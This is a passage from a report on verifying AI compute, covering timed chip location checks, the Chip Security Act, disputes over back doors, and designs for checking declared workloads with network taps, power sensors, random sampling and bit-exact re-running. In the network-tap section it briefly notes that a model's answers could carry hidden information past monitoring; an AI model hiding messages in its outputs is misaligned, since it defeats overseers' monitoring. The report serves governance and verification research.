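### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

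The governance feature closest to becoming law is much simpler than flexHEG. It checks where a chip is. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay sets a limit on the distance. If the London provider's chip answers in 2 milliseconds, it is no more than

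300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometres

from the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 9,200 kilometres from London, could not answer in less than about 61 milliseconds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software can help an honest data centre show that it still has its chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

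The Chip Security Act would make some form of check compulsory for exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department would choose the mechanism, and its options include timed location checks and periodic inspections. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a data centre might have time to hide the evidence.

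The bill has broad support in Congress. The committee approved it by 42 votes to none, according to the tracking site wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, the Senate's annual defence bill was expected to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the final defence package. The Act was not yet law on that date.

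Even if it passes, it will have little effect on renting. A location check can show that a chip is still in London, but the Jakarta company never needed to move the chip to use it, and neither would a customer in Shanghai. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses that gap with ownership checks and a limit on computing power.

An earlier draft of the Act is relevant to cloud providers. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted periodic certificates from an American-headquartered company that it had accounted for all its chips and kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of them. A cloud company could probably meet this condition using its own records, without adding anything to the chips, which would help protect its tenants' privacy. But a provider may not "operate" a chip when a customer has rented the whole server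 and runs everything on it.

### The dispute over back doors

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later, David Reber, the company's chief security officer, argued in a blog post that chips should have neither back doors nor kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would find ways to use them. He did not object to optional software that the chip's owner controls.

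Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since customers who suspect a hidden switch may buy from another company. It may be less doubtful about what is technically possible than its public position suggests. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's backers, that the tracking requirements were technically doable.

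Supporters of on-chip governance, such as CNAS, reply that it requires neither hidden monitoring nor insecure back doors. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says that timed location checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. The argument is largely convincing for location checks, because the server learns roughly where a chip is, which the owner has usually declared already, but nothing about the work the chip is doing.

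The reply is weaker on kill switches. A licence that expires unless renewed is a kill switch, and so is a firmware update that the chip needs to keep running, even if both are fully documented and the owner agreed to them. FlexHEG could drop both and only issue certificates, but then it could not enforce anything.

Remote disablement might be more acceptable if several governments shared control of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions proposals that would require a majority of them to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail. It rates remote disablement as politically speculative because the power would otherwise rest with a few chip-producing states, above all the United States. Chinese officials have an obvious interest in objecting to that concentration of power, but a company in Jakarta could raise the same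 objection.

Supporters also say chip-importing countries could benefit. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable checks could make Washington less likely to extend its export controls to more countries, so that countries that are neither rivals nor close allies could keep buying chips. CNAS suggests promising chip firms access to export markets if they build in the security features. That bargain could appeal to a data-centre owner in Indonesia, where the November rule now requires a licence for advanced chips. A company that rents chips in London gains less, because it doesn't need to import any.

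## Checks that rely on no single chip, and computing that nobody declared

A checker in a TEE examines only the workload on its own machine, and flexHEG examines only what passes through its own chip. The fifth premise of the optimistic argument is that no computing takes place outside such checks. Researchers who design AI treaties have studied the problem of undeclared computing most closely, because a state that signed a treaty could comply in one building and break the rules in another. Some of them also want checks that don't depend on any one company's chips.

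### Accurate, permitted and complete

These proposals usually start with the prover, the party whose conduct is in question, declaring what its chips did. The verifier, the party that wants evidence, then checks the declaration. Gloria Z gives the example of a company that says its data centre of 10,000 GPUs runs only certain models. An entry in its log might record that a server used model M on input X to produce output Y at a given time, with hashes in place of the model and the text.

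The log has to be accurate. It isn't if the server used a different model from the one recorded, or if the company exaggerated how much computing a job needed. The declared work also has to follow the rules, because an accurate entry can describe a forbidden use. Finally, the log has to be complete, because a company could record 9,900 of its chips perfectly and leave out the other 100.

Baker and colleagues divide completeness into two tasks, looking for undeclared work in known data centres and looking for undeclared data centres. They note that a cheat will target the weakest check, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it. Even an excellent check on model size therefore helps little if the customer can train the forbidden model somewhere else.

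Attestation can help show that a declaration is accurate, and an audit of the attested code can show whether the code follows the rules. But an attestation report describes only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second machine that runs a different model or skips the monitoring. Because the TEE isolates the two machines from each other, the first machine's report would be the same whether or not the second existed. In the Nvidia setup that gives all of a server's GPUs to one confidential machine, the second machine couldn't use those GPUs at the same time, but it could use them later or run on another server.

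A small omission can matter a great deal. If each of the 10,000 GPUs performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 1% of the data centre's computing is

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.01 = 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second

and the time needed to reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. The calculation assumes the hidden work runs at full speed. At 40% of that speed, it would take about 290 days. The missing 1% could be 100 chips or about 14 minutes a day on every chip. To keep hidden work below the limit for a year, even at full speed, the checks would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the computing. In a data centre with 200,000 such chips, the checks could miss only about 0.016%.

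### What an honest provider can account for

In most treaty proposals, the prover owns the data centre. It controls the hypervisor, the cables, the billing records and the guards, so the verifier can't trust any of them. In a rental, the suspect is a tenant who controls none of these.

This makes completeness much easier for an honest provider. The London provider assigned the Jakarta company its 500 chips, and the company can't use a 501st without the provider's knowledge. The provider can list all 63 servers and require regular verdicts from the agreed checker for each one until the rental ends. If one server sends no verdict for an hour, the provider will see the gap. The checker still has to examine the workload throughout the rental, but the provider doesn't have to search its building for unlisted chips.

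A government that distrusts the provider has no such advantage. To that government, the provider is much like the prover in a treaty, and the provider's list of chips is just another declaration. The provider and the renter might have agreed to leave some chips off the list.

Even honest providers can't enforce a limit on a customer's total computing if the customer uses several of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of how much computing each cloud company has supplied to each customer. Each provider would use the calculation that gave about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for the Jakarta company's 30-day rental. If the company rented that much from each of three providers, its total would be about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, over the treaty's limit, but each provider would truthfully report about half the limit.

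The audit proposal therefore suggests a platform on which providers share information. Renters might object, because each provider could learn how much business they give its competitors. Sending the totals to a regulator would be less intrusive, because the regulator could add them up without showing one provider another's figures. The American rule on remote access needs no platform because its threshold applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so it sets no overall limit on a customer.

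### Checking a provider's figures from outside

A government could compare the computing that a provider declares with the computing its chips appear to have done. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe several ways to do it. The government could count the hours that chips were active and assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently. It could also estimate the number of operations from power use, or check whether each job had the expected pattern of power use and data traffic.

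All of these methods leave a margin of error. Baker and colleagues say that a chip's use of its capacity can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the software. Suppose 10,000 chips run for a month and the declared jobs should have needed only 9,000. The extra chip time could have gone to hidden work or to the customer's slow code. That gap is 10% of the total, ten times the 1% in Gloria Z's example.

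Power readings alone aren't enough to show whether undeclared computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier with a perfectly reliable meter and a prover that controls everything else, including the number formats and the chips' clock speeds. Even with a perfect meter, the analysis has to assume that the declared work took place, because the meter can't confirm it.

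A meter may be better at detecting unusual activity. Kimpson and colleagues' earlier work on power was a simulation, but Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from a real GPU. The detector learned only from idling and declared inference, so it needed no examples of prohibited work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when the training used one of five disguises. When training alternated with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

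It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on the Jakarta company's 500 chips would raise nearly 1,400 false alarms a day, although one alarm is far too few to give a reliable rate. The method seems best suited to a renter that runs the same model every day. A research team that constantly changes its experiments would have trouble declaring what its normal work looks like.

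Another approach, described in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), is to send a GPU a demanding calculation with fresh random numbers and time the reply. The calculation fills the chip's arithmetic units and memory bandwidth, so a GPU secretly running other work should return its result late. In a rental, the test would also compete with work the renter had paid for. The provider might have to schedule it between rentals, when it is least informative.

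### A design that records everything and checks samples

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system meant to work even between rival states. Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts would correct it.

In this severe threat model, the prover owns the chips and may be a government working with every company in its country. The verifier may be a rival government that wants to steal the prover's models, code and data. Both have the best hackers in the world. The hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

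Cankaya assumes that a cheat wants to stay hidden, which helps the verifier. The system can then deter cheating without making it impossible, as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught is larger than the expected gain. The dishonest provider in the earlier example would take in about $41 million a year from the retailer's false recommender system. If the chance of detection were 50%, the penalty would have to exceed $82 million to outweigh that income.

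The system works in five steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data on every cable that connects a group of servers to the outside. They calculate hashes of the data without interpreting it.

2. The taps send only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the prover an identical copy, so the prover can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left.

3. The prover keeps the original data and writes a list of what each part was, such as a reply to a particular request.

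4. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching data to a sealed evaluation environment, a small group of computers with no outside connection except a few controlled links. It also supplies the model and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.

5. At least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes, re-run the calculation and apply the rules. They release a result only if they agree.

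A prover that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, or the computers' results differ, the parties have to investigate. If there are no problems, the verifier might receive only a list of the hashes that passed.

In this system, the two sides never have to trust the same digital chip. This avoids the problem of vendor distrust, which weakens TEEs in a treaty. Both sides must trust some optical parts, but these are much simpler than processors. For example, one type of splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

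Re-running a large model requires powerful chips, which are hard to secure. Cankaya proposes letting an untrusted AI chip do the calculation without receiving the prover's claimed output. A small trusted computer then compares the two outputs. A compromised chip couldn't copy the claimed output, because it would never have received it.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 per H100 in one of their estimates. At that price, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, so the targets would be $30 million and $3 million. Cankaya also wants the system to use existing components and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet built a complete system that would show whether these goals are realistic.

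The design replaces some of the trust in chips with trust in guards. They have to monitor continuously who enters the data centre, what equipment those people touch, the cables, the perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors also have to examine random samples of the optical parts and seals. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a capable state in the near future. If even one cable bypassed the taps, the hashes would still be accurate, but they would miss the traffic on that cable.

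### What 300 samples can show

The verifier can keep costs low because it checks only a small sample. Suppose that 1% of the records break the rules. A randomly chosen record then has a 99% chance of being innocent, and the chance that 300 random records are all innocent is

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049

so the chance of finding at least one violation is about 95%. In general, if a share *p* of the records break the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

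| Records checked | Chance of finding a violation if 1% break the rules | Chance if 0.1% break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

A sample of 300 records is about as informative for a total of a billion as for a million, which makes the method attractive for large data centres.

However, the records have to be complete. If the prover in Gloria Z's example left 1% of its computing out of the log, the verifier could check every entry and find nothing wrong. The prover also has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, which is why the taps send the hashes immediately.

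Re-running a computation can show that a declared model produced a declared answer, but somebody still has to screen the answer to decide whether it was permitted. If 1% of records are forbidden and the screening recognises only half of them, the chance of catching a violation with 300 samples falls from 95% to 78%. If the screening also wrongly flags 1% of innocent records, each sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms.

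Random sampling could easily miss a rare but serious violation. If one answer in a million helped somebody build a weapon, 300 samples would have a 0.03% chance of including such an answer. Sampling is much better at catching a training run disguised as ordinary work, because such a run would take up a noticeable share of the records.

### Tests of the parts

Until recently, it was unclear whether a verifier could repeat an AI calculation exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With two significant digits, adding 1.0, 0.04 and 0.04 from left to right gives 1.0, because each step rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.08, which rounds to 1.1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on its hardware and software. If the verifier has to tolerate small differences, a prover may be able to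 hide a change among them.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this on Nvidia GPUs rented from two cloud companies. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the chip model, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same. The result also depended on how many requests the chip handled together. That number changes constantly, but the prover can record it as one whole number for each pass through the model. The main exception was a few compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

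Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. Most of the tests covered separate parts of a model with 4 billion weights, and one covered a complete pass through it. A verifier might therefore be able to check Nvidia calculations without trusting an Nvidia chip.

The program is not yet efficient. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating AI chips costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using them. At that rate, checking 300 requests would cost as much as running 3 million. This would still be affordable for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, which Cankaya calculates handles about 17 billion requests a day.

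The experiments covered only inference. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick two consecutive saved copies of the model and repeat the training between them. Researchers have run only limited tests of the defences against false training records.

The network tap is at an earlier stage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a detailed design but have not yet tested it in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Much of the technology already exists. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt, according to Cankaya's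 draft.

The tap monitors the data centre's connections to the outside. It is meant to stop the results of hidden computing from leaving, but it wouldn't stop the computing itself. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers could still carry hidden information, and say that exact re-running is one of the main ways to prevent this.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed computers. Cankaya's draft cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model, covering 2,048 word fragments. That result is more promising than the earlier figure of up to 15 minutes for one fragment, because a verifier can check a finished answer in one pass. One GPU could produce about 108 proofs a day, and ten about 1,100. If none of the 1,100 failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.28% of the answers were false reports.

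### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for treaties, based on their reading and on interviews with 18 experts. Each layer is a set of methods that could, if fully developed, check compliance without the other layers. The last column of the table covers how each layer would apply to a rental instead.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Use in a rental |
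|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own signed records | Partly available, and the same features help protect the renter |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or servers | Possible if the provider sees only encrypted traffic |
| Analog sensors | Power and other physical readings, with samples re-run on trusted chips | Easy for the provider to install, though a distrustful government needs its own |
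| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report a violation | Provider's staff may know little about the workload |
| Interviews | Staff who answer an inspector's questions | Renter's staff may be abroad |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Needs nobody's consent, and is one of the things a foreign renter fears |

The workload certificates described earlier belong to the first layer. Cankaya's design belongs mainly to the second, but it also re-runs samples, a technique from the third.

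Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could be ready soonest, while the technical ones will probably remain possible to circumvent until there is substantial progress. They note that 287 people are publicly listed as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, which means many people might notice a violation in a project of that size. This is less reassuring for a rental, because a small chemistry company might need only a handful of people to train its model, and the provider's engineers might never learn what it was for. Microsoft's case shows that insiders can matter, but the customer in that case was large, and sources within the customer's organisation also spoke to journalists.

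Cankaya's taps can't find a data centre that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, and using satellite images, inspections and whistleblowers to look for hidden sites. An honest provider can't know whether its customer is using somebody else's hidden site.

### What a rental would change

Cankaya's design protects the prover's secrets from the verifier but not a renter's secrets from the provider, because in a treaty the prover owns both the secrets and the building. If the London provider took the prover's place, it would keep readable copies of the Jakarta company's traffic, which would break the promise of privacy.

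The renter would therefore have to keep the original data itself, and the taps would have to hash encrypted traffic. Cankaya and colleagues' design allows encrypted traffic, as long as somebody keeps the keys for later checks. But the workload would run on servers that the provider could open, so the renter would need a TEE and probably an independent guard as well. The renter would then still have to trust a chip vendor, even if the government did not have to.

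The three computers in the sealed evaluation environment would need different owners too. The renter, the government and a third party acceptable to both could each supply one. Cankaya prefers to put them inside the prover's data centre so that confidential data never leaves, but a foreign renter might not want them in the provider's building. A neutral site would solve that problem, but the data would have to be moved there. Cankaya thinks the environment could be as small as three racks, which would be easier to guard than a whole data centre.

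The type of work also matters because the design assumes that re-running can explain nearly all the data that leaves the servers. That is plausible for a company that answers customers' requests with a fixed model, but much less so for researchers who log in, edit code and download partial results all day. For the Jakarta company's training run, the taps would have to surround all 63 servers or cover the much faster links between them, which are harder and more expensive to tap.

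Keeping the records creates another risk for the renter. A company that promises to delete its users' prompts immediately couldn't keep them for later checks. A company that made no such promise would still be storing data that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

Few rentals would justify the full design. An honest provider that only wants to check its renter already controls the building and knows which chips it has assigned, so it could run a checker in a TEE. The taps, guards and extra computers become useful when a government suspects that the provider and renter are working together, and a billion-dollar contract might be large enough to pay for them.

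A cheaper arrangement would extend the earlier idea of hashing the training data for a later investigation. The renter could send the government a hash of its models, data and logs each day and keep the originals. The hashes wouldn't show whether the renter had left anything out, and if the renter had closed or deleted its files before the investigation, the government would have nothing to check.
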